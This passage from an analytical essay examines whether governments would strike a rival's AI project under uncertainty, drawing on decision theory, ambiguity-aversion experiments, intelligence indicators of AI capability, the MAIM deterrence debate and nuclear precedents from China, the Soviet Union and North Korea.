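The report moves the range without making it much narrower. The worst-case leader would strike even without a warning, because the top of the range would still be 0.47, above the break-even point. Bewley's leader wouldn't strike even after a warning, because the bottom of the range would be only 0.28, below that point. The signal therefore changes neither leader's decision, though the midpoint leader values it highly.

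They would need more evidence to change their decisions. Two independent warnings would raise the lowest p to about 0.58 and convince Bewley's leader to attack. Two reports without a warning would bring the highest p down to about 0.25, and the worst-case leader could stand down. A perfect signal would be enough on its own, and even the worst-case leader would wait for it if the window were sure to stay open, since the loss from waiting would then be at most 28. But if q might be higher than about 0.29, the worst-case leader strikes at once, while the midpoint leader would still wait at any q below 1.

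### What experiments have found

People may not follow any of these rules consistently. Also, Ellsberg's bets were about winning money, while a leader choosing between a war and a dangerous rival is choosing between losses. Most of the studies reviewed in *Ambiguity attitudes*, by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, found that people facing losses were either indifferent to ambiguity or liked it.

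For *Off the Charts* (2018), L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. One urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The balls in a second, opaque urn also had numbers from 1 to 8, but some numbers might be missing and others repeated. The students chose between gambles on the urns and various sure amounts, which showed how much they valued each gamble. They could win up to €20, adjusted for local prices, or lose up to €20 that the experimenters had given them.

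The students would give up an average of about 8 percentage points of their chance of winning to avoid ambiguity when they stood to gain. The equivalent figure for losses was only about 3 points, and it depended heavily on how likely the loss was. The researchers' simplest regression implies an aversion of about 7 points when the chance of losing is one in eight, and almost none when it is seven in eight.

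Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used a more natural source of uncertainty, the movements of stock indices. Their two experiments found a similar but stronger pattern: people disliked ambiguity when losses were unlikely and sought it when losses were likely. A leader who thinks decisive AI is unlikely might therefore be more alarmed by vague odds than by precise ones. If the leader thinks it is almost inevitable, vague odds might offer hope and a reason to hold back.

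But the odds of war would be vague too. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader in the original example has the same attitudes as the students. With p = 0.4 and a 10% chance of a major war, striking and never striking both have an expected loss of 40. The regression implies that the leader would treat the ambiguous 40% chance of decisive AI roughly like a known 44%, and the ambiguous 10% chance of major war like a known 17%. The expected loss then becomes 44 for never striking and about 57 for striking, so the leader does not strike.

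This is partly because people are most averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, and here the unlikely loss is the war. It is also because the example counts a major war as a loss of 250 and decisive AI as a loss of 100. If both were 250, the two adjustments would almost cancel out at the break-even point. So ordinary ambiguity aversion can favour restraint where the worst-case rule favours attack, but only for someone who thinks war would be worse than decisive AI.

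### From students to heads of state

Those adjusted figures deserve little weight. A €20 loss is a poor proxy for a war, and l'Haridon and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes to ambiguity change even when the stakes merely double. They also found that individual students differed enormously, and their best model, which included sex, age and field of study, explained only about 3% of that variation. Since characteristics like these barely help predict which students dislike ambiguity, a foreign ministry can't expect to work out a particular president's attitude from a biography.

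Some of the variation was probably inconsistency. The features of the gambles explained between 10% and 19% of the remaining variation in attitudes to ambiguity, compared with about 75% for ordinary gambles with known odds.

Ambiguity aversion may not be the normal attitude. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which event to bet on and found that a large majority were neutral toward ambiguity. Trautmann and van de Kuilen report limited evidence that attitudes measured in the laboratory are linked to decisions in ordinary life. For example, l'Haridon and colleagues mention a field experiment in India that found no link between measured ambiguity aversion and buying insurance.

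There are also reasons to think the students' aversion was weaker than a leader's would be. The experimenters assured the students of anonymity because scrutiny can make people more averse to ambiguity, and few decisions attract more scrutiny than starting a war. They also presented the two urns in separate parts of the experiment, although people usually show the strongest aversion when they can compare known and unknown odds directly. Leaders usually compare their options side by side in briefings. If a leader reads a confident casualty estimate on one page and on the next that nobody knows what the rival is building, the contrast itself could affect the decision.

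Ert and Trautmann (2014), in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, found that letting people try out the options before choosing reversed the usual preferences about ambiguity. A leader can't try out a nuclear crisis or a rival's decisive AI. The closest substitute is probably a war game, but its designers have to invent the odds. Small acts of sabotage offer real experience, but a government that has carried out several without serious consequences may underestimate the risks of a missile strike.

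### Is ambiguity the main danger before AGI?

Mueller's July 2025 RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what might lead governments to attack a rival's AI programme. According to the abstract, uncertainty about AGI could push leaders towards or away from a strike.

The decision rules help explain how both could be true. Mueller's reason for restraint is uncertainty about the danger, which is enough for Bewley's leader. A worst-case leader would see that uncertainty as a reason to attack, and only uncertainty about the strike as a reason to hold back. Real leaders may be less consistent than either, but an adviser who wants to restrain a worst-case leader should talk less about doubts over AGI and more about what could go wrong with the attack.

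In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller leans towards restraint. He expects AI to make events less predictable, but thinks this may not be a severe problem because leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. Major wars between great powers should remain the easiest to deter, since their costs are clearly high. In the example, if everyone agrees that C is above 70, even the worst-case leader holds back.

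Mueller's argument is weaker in two situations he describes. Smaller attacks may seem to involve little risk or sacrifice, so a leader might sabotage a project they would never bomb. And leaders who expect disaster even if they keep the peace may no longer see war as the risky choice. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might plausibly feel similarly desperate.

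Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of that volume, sees ambiguity as the main source of danger. She worries less about AGI itself than about a long period before it arrives, when states may misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. In her view, a faster and more transparent race could be safer because states would come to share the same expectations. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed. He thinks racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

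In the example, a faster race would probably raise q, so it could provoke the leader to strike before the ambiguity has had time to clear. Transparency could reduce ambiguity without closing the window, but it would dissuade a worst-case leader from striking only if it brought the highest credible p below 0.4. If it showed that p was between 0.5 and 0.6, the range would be much narrower, but a leader who had to strike now or never would attack under any of the rules, including Bewley's.

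## Would waiting reveal whether a rival's AI is decisive?

The earlier example assumed that a leader who waited six months would get a signal that correctly flagged 70% of decisive projects and falsely flagged 20% of harmless ones. A real intelligence service would have to achieve those rates with whatever it could observe about the rival's chips, buildings, published models, staff, weapons trials and secrets.

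Most of this evidence is about capability (what the rival's systems can do today) or nearness (how soon much stronger ones will arrive). The leader also needs evidence of decisiveness, but a government can observe very little in peacetime that bears directly on it.

### Chips, power and buildings

Large data centres are hard to hide. A government can photograph the construction, estimate the power supply and follow shipments of chips. These observations mainly help it judge how close the rival is to a stronger model, because training one usually takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute".

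They are less useful for identifying a bid for dominance, because so much ordinary construction is under way. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP. An analyst in Beijing would struggle to pick out the one site meant for such a bid.

A chip count can also be too low. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, so even a complete count of the chips inside China would miss some that Chinese companies use.

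Even an accurate count of a rival's chips would leave out its software. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' progress partly to talent, loopholes in export controls, and "distillation attacks", which illicitly extract innovations from American companies' models. Anthropic has a stake in this explanation because it competes with these laboratories, but a rival that can copy abilities needs fewer chips than one that has to develop them.

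Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that it is hard to verify what a given computer is being used for. He doubts that signals visible from outside could alone distinguish civilian from military use.

### Published models and the ones kept back

Published models are the best public evidence of capability, because outsiders can test them. Several Chinese companies release their model weights, which makes testing easier. CNAS's *Red Lines* assesses the capabilities, design choices and security flaws of China's most advanced systems. But a developer can train a model to do well on a popular benchmark, or withhold its best model and publish a weaker one.

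American companies already keep some of their strongest models from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. A JPMorganChase report on US-China competition says that the bank had tested Mythos, but that the report uses none of the non-public insights from those tests. The bank therefore knew things about a leading model that foreign governments did not, unless they had spies. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

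A foreign government could at least learn that Mythos existed, because Anthropic announced it. A secret state project would probably announce nothing, and a company might not announce its best model if it used it only for its own research. A rival's public models therefore show only the minimum it can do, and its best models may be weeks ahead of them or much further.

Tests of whether AI can automate AI research help estimate how close decisive AI is, since successful automation could make progress much faster. But outsiders can run such tests only on models they can access, so a foreign government can learn little from the results about unreleased systems.

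A poor result could also be falsely reassuring. An AI that can't invent new methods by itself can still save researchers a lot of time, so a laboratory's research might be speeding up anyway.

### Staff, trials and secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states also watch what scientists at AI developers are doing professionally. If a laboratory suddenly recruited sonar experts, that might indicate what it hoped to do with its AI, but not whether the AI could do it. If well-known researchers stopped publishing, they might have joined a secret project, or their employer might have become more protective of its commercial secrets.

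Military trials bear more directly on decisiveness. If a rival's AI repeatedly found the rival's own submarines in trials, the leader would have good reason to worry. But the navy running the trials chooses the conditions, and a real enemy would respond with decoys and new tactics. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos so they could attack North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this expensive, highly technical project as mildly successful at best and easy for the enemy to spoof. A foreign observer who saw only the equipment might have been far more impressed. Observers can also underestimate a rival, because a state with a cyberweapon that works only once has a strong reason not to demonstrate it.

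Sources inside the laboratories offer the best evidence of how capable a rival's AI is and how close it is to being decisive, because they could reveal unreleased models, internal test results and plans. China can probably get this evidence more easily than the United States can. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that security at leading American laboratories is far from good enough to stop attacks that hostile states make a priority. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because China's authoritarian system puts fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence. He also warns that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. Washington should therefore be careful about treating a lack of alarming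 reports as good news.

### Why decisiveness is harder to see

A spy who could read every file in the rival's best laboratory would learn what the models could do on every internal test, but might not learn whether the AI was decisive. Even the people who built it might not know, because that depends partly on the other side's submarines, networks and willingness to take risks, which they can't inspect. Fearon's point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions applies to the rival's generals as much as to the leader's analysts.

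Some military advantages may become visible only when they are used, and even then the victim might not recognise them. According to a commentary listed in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on novel AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Even after a cyberattack that cut off its electricity, the leader might not know whether the rival had a decisive weapon or skilled hackers.

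The threshold may also be clear only in hindsight. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. The point at which AI becomes decisive should be even harder to date, because its owner also has to turn the technology into usable power.

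Experts' first impressions of a new technology are not a dependable substitute either. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that people have compared earlier non-kinetic technologies, such as the internet and automation, to nuclear weapons, even when scholars found the comparisons misleading.

In the running example, let p = 0.6 again, but split it into a 75% chance that decisive AI is possible and an independent 80% chance that the rival is on course to build it if it is. As before, L = 100, C = 40 and a strike is certain to work. Suppose excellent spies will establish within six months whether the rival is on course, but will learn nothing about whether decisive AI is possible. The leader will strike if the rival is on course, because p rises to 0.75, and stand down otherwise. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.8 × 40 = 32, compared with 40 from striking now.

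| What six months of waiting would settle | Expected cost of waiting | Value of the option to wait | Striking now is better if the chance that the window closes (q) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the rival is on course | 32 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Whether decisive AI is possible | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Both | 24 | 16 | 0.44 |

Knowing exactly how far the rival has got is therefore worth only half as much as the perfect signal. It is worth nothing to a leader who shares Fearon's doubts and would not strike whatever that progress was.

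A government might get some of the missing evidence by testing whether AI as strong as the rival's can find its submarines or break into its command networks. A failure wouldn't prove that the rival would fail too, but a success would be a serious warning and would show the government what to fix. This is easier for the country that is ahead. The United States leads China by some months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI repeated in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. If that lead holds, Washington could run such tests before China had comparable systems, while Beijing would have to judge American AI that it couldn't yet reproduce.

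### Arnold's observability problem

MAIM's threats can work only if each state knows when a rival is making a bid for AI dominance. Arnold thinks both the United States and China are prone to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model architecture and discover too late that China has superintelligence.

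He gives four reasons. The indicators that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise (compute, chips and data centres) are unreliable, because new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. Development is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. And spying itself could cause a crisis, particularly because a state close enough to monitor a project may also be close enough to steal from it.

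Arnold's point about speed is the most serious for a leader hoping to wait. If each side knows it could miss a rapid breakthrough, each may expect the other to attack on weak evidence, which gives each a reason to attack first. In the example, poor observation would then raise q as well as weaken the signal. Arnold still thinks better indicators and clear thresholds for action could make deterrence more stable.

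Better indicators would help a government judge how capable a rival's AI is and how near it is to superintelligence. But Arnold largely assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain dominance, and so doesn't explain how a government could check this. A leader who doubts that assumption couldn't settle the matter by tracking the rival's algorithms. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect capable states to threaten projects "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". States can act on such perceptions, but a threat based on a mistaken one could lead to a needless war.

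A leader could try to avoid the problem by choosing a more observable threshold, such as a training run above a certain size, and acting whenever the rival crosses it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a similar idea behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The proposal assumes there is some level of progress that others can detect and interrupt before smarter-than-human AI exists.

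A tripwire of this kind speeds up the decision, but the leader still has to decide where to set it. With C = 40, L = 100 and s = 1, striking every project that crosses the line is better than ignoring them all only if more than 40% of those projects would be decisive. Nobody knows that percentage. If the leader sets the line high enough to be confident that a project crossing it would be decisive, the rival may be too close to finishing to stop by the time it crosses.

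### Would a faster, more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When governments can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because governments have no equivalent of a missile count for it, and companies may act in ways their governments didn't intend.

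Kreps thinks faster progress would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help governments predict crises, for example by modelling how a rival would interpret a blockade. In the running example, such forecasts would mostly reduce uncertainty about C, since a leader could better predict how the rival might retaliate. But governments would have these forecasts only once AGI existed, and she accepts that they could make matters worse if officials treated a model's errors as neutral truth.

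Her argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Companies could keep their designs and training data secret, but key governments and rival companies could follow benchmark performance, the scale of training and similar signs of capability. She suggests that compute tracking, hardware audits and patterns of energy use could provide some of this information without intrusive inspections. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage.

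Brundage considers speed itself a danger. He points out that stable nuclear deterrence took years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between militaries, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also saw competition reducing safety testing. In 2025, he found that companies typically reported giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.

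Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so faster progress could remove many years of dangerous ambiguity. Brundage forecasts it for the end of 2027. If he is right, hurrying would remove little ambiguity, and governments would lose time they badly need. Forecasts have moved towards his view since both chapters appeared, which weakens the case for speed more than the case for transparency.

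The indicators Kreps lists are all signs of progress. Full transparency about them would help a leader estimate much better how close a rival is to AGI, but the leader could still disagree with Fearon about whether AGI would defeat a nuclear power.

Agreement on transparency may also be hardest to reach when it matters most. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a US-China agreement under which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and allow some monitoring. He thinks both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no incentive to warn its rival. A refusal to join might therefore look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove much, because monitoring can also expose valuable secrets, as Daley notes.

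Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators argued over inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

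### What Stokes recommended, and what the headlines claimed

Stokes's August 2026 CNAS report recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that leading systems cross. Tracking performance would partly answer Arnold's objection, because it can reveal algorithmic advances that counting chips would miss. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and rehearsing situations in which Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI.

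RAND has run a series of exercises in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through a crisis during the development of advanced AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such exercises can't reveal whether a real rival's AI is decisive, but officials can use them to learn which facts they would want and don't have.

Stokes made a similar point at an online event in September. According to 华侨网, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This advice is useful even to opponents of a strike, provided officials also say in advance what would lead them to abandon the plan. Otherwise they may end up searching for reasons to attack.

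The executive summary mentions intervention but not bombing, though the full report does discuss strikes. According to 华侨网, the report's options include attacking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, even before China has achieved AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

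Some coverage presented this contingency planning as a recommendation to attack. The headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, describes a crazy proposal that the US bomb China's AGI data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also describes strikes as the report's recommendation.

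Other criticism didn't depend on this exaggeration. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told reporters that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. 华侨网 noted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argued that openly discussing such strikes still poisons the atmosphere.

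## When have governments held back from striking an uncertain weapons programme?

No government has yet had to decide whether to bomb a great power's AI project, so the closest precedents are decisions about nuclear programmes. In those cases too, leaders suspected that a rival was building something dangerous, could see only part of it, and expected an attack to become harder once the project succeeded.

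The comparison between nuclear programmes and AI projects has limits. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but nobody knows what AGI could do to a nuclear power. Bombing may also set a nuclear programme back further than an AI project, because a nuclear programme depends on a few large plants and on material that engineers can't copy like a computer file. Finally, other countries can learn that a nuclear programme has succeeded when a test shakes the ground and leaves debris in the air, but AI projects produce no equivalent sign of success.

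The first difference is smaller than it looks, though. American officials in the 1960s knew what a bomb would do to a city, but they did not know what having one would let China do to its neighbours, and they disagreed about that roughly as widely as Fearon and Hendrycks disagree about AGI.

### The United States and China's bomb, 1963–64

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to reconstruct the debate in President John F. Kennedy's government over China's nuclear programme. In January 1963, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president feared a nuclear-armed China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Kennedy expected the Chinese to be America's main antagonists from the late 1960s onwards. But nobody in his government had yet completed a thorough analysis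 of what a Chinese bomb would change.

American officials studied many ways to attack China's nuclear programme. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed sabotage or invasion by Nationalist Chinese forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional bombing, and a tactical nuclear strike. That September, Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, and asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down. In December, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air raids. It required so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

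Kennedy particularly wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet support might determine whether China escalated or quickly gave way. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, quotes the head of the US arms control agency telling Kennedy that, with Moscow's cooperation, they could deal with China even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". But when Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. He expected the bomb to make China more restrained, because he thought the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

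*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that in early 1961 the US Air Force thought China might test a bomb by the end of that year, while the CIA had suggested 1963. Over the next two and a half years, the United States flew 24 satellite missions, and Taiwanese pilots photographed Chinese sites from U-2 spy planes. The intelligence agencies learned a great deal but did not correct their main mistake, which was to assume that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had. Analysts mistook part of the Baotou complex for a plutonium reactor and thought that a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready.

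Lanzhou had produced weapons-grade uranium by January 1964. That August, the CIA forecast that China would not test a bomb before 1965. On October 15, CIA scientists said a test could come at any time and probably would within six to eight months. China tested a uranium bomb the next day. A sabotage raid on Baotou alone would probably not have prevented the test.

### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

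The most influential analysis assessed how much a Chinese bomb would matter, and it relied little on new photographs. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, argued in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. The United States could devastate China, which couldn't yet strike American territory. He therefore thought China very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its mainland came under serious attack. He worried more about the political effects, because frightened neighbours might accommodate Beijing and India might build its own bomb.

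In the running example, this is an argument that L is small. If C stays at 40 and L falls from 100 to 30, a strike is not worthwhile even for a leader who is certain the threat is real.

In April 1964, Robert Johnson completed *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, a top-secret study of possible attacks. He estimated that an attack would at best put China's plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. He saw no obvious way for the United States to bring about some basic change in that time, and without one it would then have to consider attacking again in worse conditions. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important sites.

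A covert raid also had problems. He thought a team of 100 men from Taiwan might briefly overwhelm the guards at one site and do some damage before the Chinese destroyed the team. China might then make superficial repairs so that analysts couldn't tell from photographs whether the reactor still worked. Or it might attack Taiwan, forcing the United States to choose between a wider conflict and letting down an ally.

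Robert Johnson also considered what would happen if the United States waited. He expected analysts to have examined photographs of all of China within a year, although they might still miss a small reactor. But once China had a stockpile, the Air Force would have to attack airfields and missile sites as well as factories, and other governments would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power. He wrote that it was better militarily to act early, but he thought the United States needed major Chinese aggression to justify an attack politically, and he recognised that this might never come. Although he saw that waiting would make a strike harder, he advised against one because he didn't think the danger outweighed the drawbacks.

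Other officials thought Robert Johnson was far too relaxed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Henry Rowen of the Pentagon called the implications over 15 years "horrendous" and suggested that the first Soviet nuclear test might have encouraged Stalin to launch the Korean War. Walt Rostow, Johnson's superior, replied that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. An October 1964 Pentagon paper warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might raise the prospect of 100 million American deaths. Just before China's first test, official estimates of the stakes ranged from a manageable political problem to the loss of about half the US population.

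The intelligence agencies couldn't settle this argument. Their July 1963 estimate predicted that China's leaders would behave rationally but did not rule out "radical new external courses", so a president could hardly use it to set a value for p. Burr describes how Richard Ewing, a State Department intelligence official, tried to have the passage about radical courses removed. Ewing thought the agencies had included it so that they could say afterwards that they had given a warning.

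### Lyndon Johnson lets the test happen

On September 15, 1964, Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy the previous November, accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than for the United States to launch an unprovoked attack alone. The advisers kept open the option of attacking the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action, which might include a preventive attack. Ten days later, Bundy raised the problem with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

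Bundy had earlier been attracted to a strike, so the president wasn't simply following his most cautious advisers. Burr and Richelson think the president held back mainly because he was determined to avoid a war with China, as he later showed in Vietnam. He was also seven weeks from an election and running as the candidate of peace. It isn't clear how much of Robert Johnson's work he had read, although the secretary of state had sent him a summary.

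### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Within five years, Moscow had decided that a Chinese bomb mattered after all. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. This time Washington wasn't interested, because it was beginning to seek better relations with Beijing. American officials made clear that an attack would concern them.

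China had become much harder to attack safely. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and probably had a few weapons it could use against Soviet territory. For Moscow, though, the more important change since 1964 may have been the growing hostility between the two countries. By waiting, Soviet leaders had learned valuable information about China's intentions but had also given it time to arm.

Historians know much less about the Soviet debate than about the American one, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the defence minister wanted a massive nuclear attack. In his account, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that one or two bombs would not defeat a country as large as China and that the Soviet Union might find itself in an endless war. Shevchenko was not in the leadership,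 so his account calls for some caution. But if it is broadly right, Moscow mainly feared what China would do after a successful strike.

Soviet leaders could learn about some of the consequences of an attack by asking Washington, as they did, and about others by talking to Beijing. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September. Border talks began in October, and the Soviet Union never attacked China's nuclear sites. The two countries remained enemies for many years, but neither used nuclear weapons against the other.

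### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In May 1994, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. American officials thought the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. They feared that a nuclear-armed North Korea would threaten its neighbours, encourage them to build their own weapons, or sell plutonium abroad. The CIA already thought it more likely than not that the country had one or two bombs, made from plutonium it had secretly extracted a few years earlier.

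International inspectors had hoped to check this by testing selected rods, which would have revealed the reactor's history. The North Koreans unloaded the rods so quickly, and in such disorder, that by early June the inspectors had lost the chance. Waiting might have provided this information, but it instead gave North Korea time to destroy it. There was also little time left for a useful strike, because once the rods had cooled, North Korea could extract the plutonium and hide it where American bombs wouldn't reach.

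William Perry, the defence secretary, had a plan to bomb Yongbyon. He and Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary, later wrote that they were highly confident of destroying the site without releasing radioactivity into the air. The raid would have missed any bomb already hidden elsewhere, but it would probably have kept North Korea from using the fuel rods to build a larger arsenal, at least for some years.

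Perry was much more worried about how North Korea would respond, because it had a large army and many heavy guns within range of Seoul. Military advisers told President Bill Clinton in May that a war might kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days, as well as a great many civilians. Even if a strike had only a one in five chance of starting such a war, the expected number of military casualties would have been more than 100,000.

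Perry preferred to seek sanctions and send reinforcements to South Korea. That was dangerous too, because North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On June 16, Clinton was discussing the reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter he was willing to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium and let inspectors monitor Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

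The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted the plutonium from the rods and, in 2006, tested its first bomb. It now has dozens of nuclear weapons and has tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

### Would better information have led to an attack?

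By late September 1964, American officials thought China might test a bomb at any moment, and the State Department told the press so. The United States still didn't attack, which suggests that doubt about the test date wasn't holding it back. A complete map of China's nuclear sites would have made a strike more effective, but China could still have rebuilt the sites or attacked Taiwan.

Doubt about China's intentions played some part, since the president's advisers kept open the option of striking if war broke out. That resembles the option value of waiting, with Chinese aggression as the signal. But the advisers had otherwise made up their minds. Robert Johnson was fairly confident that China would be cautious, so his advice was closer to accepting the bomb than to asking for more time.

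Better intelligence might even have made Clinton less willing to attack. Proof that North Korea already had a bomb would have meant that a war could have been more destructive, and the raid would probably have left that bomb intact. He held back mainly because he feared a war, and diplomacy then gave him a way to reduce the danger without starting one or simply waiting. The running example has no such option. The Soviet evidence is too thin to show whether better intelligence would have changed Moscow's decision, but by August 1969 Moscow hardly needed more proof that China was hostile and had nuclear weapons.

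None of these leaders seems to have put off a strike mainly to learn more about the weapon, so the cases only weakly support the idea that uncertainty about a rival's project favours delay. Uncertainty about the strike itself, especially about how the target would retaliate, mattered more. Three famous cases can't show how often governments hold back, and they leave out every decision that ended in an attack.

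### What hindsight can and can't settle

China's bomb did not bring the disaster Kennedy feared. China didn't use it to overrun its neighbours, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The historian Gordon Chang told the Los Angeles Times that the effect of a strike on US-Chinese relations would have been "almost unthinkable".

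A government that considers only whether a new nuclear power will attack anyone overlooks the harm that country can do by spreading nuclear technology. Rowen warned in 1964 that China might pass on nuclear technology, and China later helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan then supplied enrichment technology to North Korea, which helped Syria build the reactor that the United States declined to bomb in 2007. A strike that delayed China's programme by four or five years might not have prevented any of this.

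China's restraint also doesn't prove that Robert Johnson's estimate was right. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in five, it probably wouldn't have happened. And the United States had time to correct a mistake, because China didn't deploy missiles that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s. A leader who wrongly dismisses a rival's AI might have much less time to correct the mistake.

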